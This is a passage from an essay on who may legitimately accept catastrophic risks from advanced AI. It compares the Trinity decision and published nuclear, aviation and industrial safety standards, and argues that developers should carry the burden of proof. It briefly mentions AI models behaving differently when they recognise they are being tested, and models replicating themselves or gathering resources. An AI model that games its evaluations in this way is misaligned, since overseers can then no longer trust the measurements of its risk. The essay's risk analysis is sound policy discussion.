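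In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, later disputed her account. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths. If Compton did use that limit, almost none of the people at risk knew about it.

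The decision to go ahead with Trinity fails nearly every test of legitimacy, but it rested on better evidence than anyone has for advanced AI. The physicists could use known laws to calculate whether a fireball would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. AI developers have no comparable theory. Häggström notes a similarity between Konopinski's report and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The OpenAI report concludes that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and OpenAI released it even though the report also says that further research is needed.

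Nuclear power and aviation offer a better model of procedure, because public regulators have published what they consider acceptable:

| Risk | Who set the standard | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor accident quickly killing somebody who lives nearby | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1986 | No more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, or about one in two million a year |
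| A failure that would destroy an airliner | American and European aviation regulators | About one in a billion per flight hour, for each kind of failure |
| An industrial accident that kills at least 50 people | UK Health and Safety Executive, 2001 | No more than once in 5,000 years at a single site |

(The American nuclear figure is a goal that guides the regulator, not a condition of each plant's licence.)

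A 1% risk of extinction would expose each person to 20,000 times the yearly danger that the nuclear goal allows for a plant's neighbours. An airliner that only just met the standard for one kind of failure would have to fly nonstop for ten million hours, or more than 1,100 years, before the chance of that failure reached about 1%. Axios makes the same contrast by imagining Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft, which almost nobody would then board, has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

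Copying one of these numbers into an AI law can produce absurd results. If a regulator tightened the British industrial standard in proportion to the number of deaths, the standard would allow an accident that killed all 8.2 billion people at most once in 820 billion years. No AI developer could demonstrate that it met this limit, and neither could the operator of a biology laboratory or a nuclear arsenal.

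These standards also depend on measurement. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail because they have records from thousands of them. An AI model, unlike a valve, might perform better when it recognises that it is being tested. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators then changed the rules, but nobody would be alive to do this after human extinction.

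Even measured risks can turn out worse than expected. American regulators use a benchmark of one serious core accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had melted five cores. That is about one per 2,900 years, more than three times the benchmark rate, although many of those reactors weren't American. The nuclear industry could learn from these accidents because humanity survived them, but an AI catastrophe might leave no one to discover that the estimated risk was too low by a factor of three.

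The order in which people decide does carry over to AI. A public body says in advance how much risk it will accept, and the operator then has to show that its plant or aircraft meets that standard. Häggström wants AI developers to bear the same burden of proof and show before deployment that the risk is small. If they can't measure the risk, the regulator can still limit what the system is able to reach, or refuse permission until someone finds a way to measure it.

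### Leaving it to the companies is also a decision

Although none of the four authorities passes all five tests today, a government that stays out of the decision is still partly responsible for it, just as a city council is if it lets a firm store explosives next to a school. A government that could restrict a dangerous launch and doesn't is allowing a few executives to accept the risk, and of the four candidates, executives have the weakest authority from the people exposed.

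The same reasoning applies to governments that forbid delegation. Their decision also leads to deaths, and the patients who die waiting are entitled to ask who authorised it. But a temporary refusal needs less authority than a launch, because the people left out can still argue for a different decision next year. That advantage shrinks as the refusal gets longer, and disappears if officials make the ban permanent or keep the reasons for it secret.

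The authority a decision needs also depends on how far the harm could spread. A hospital's managers can reasonably approve an AI that orders tests for patients who agree to it, under national medical rules. The AI company in the opening example can decide alone to let its model run experiments on isolated machines. But putting the same model in charge of training its successor could endanger people in every country, and nobody has authorised the company's board or its government to accept that risk for them.
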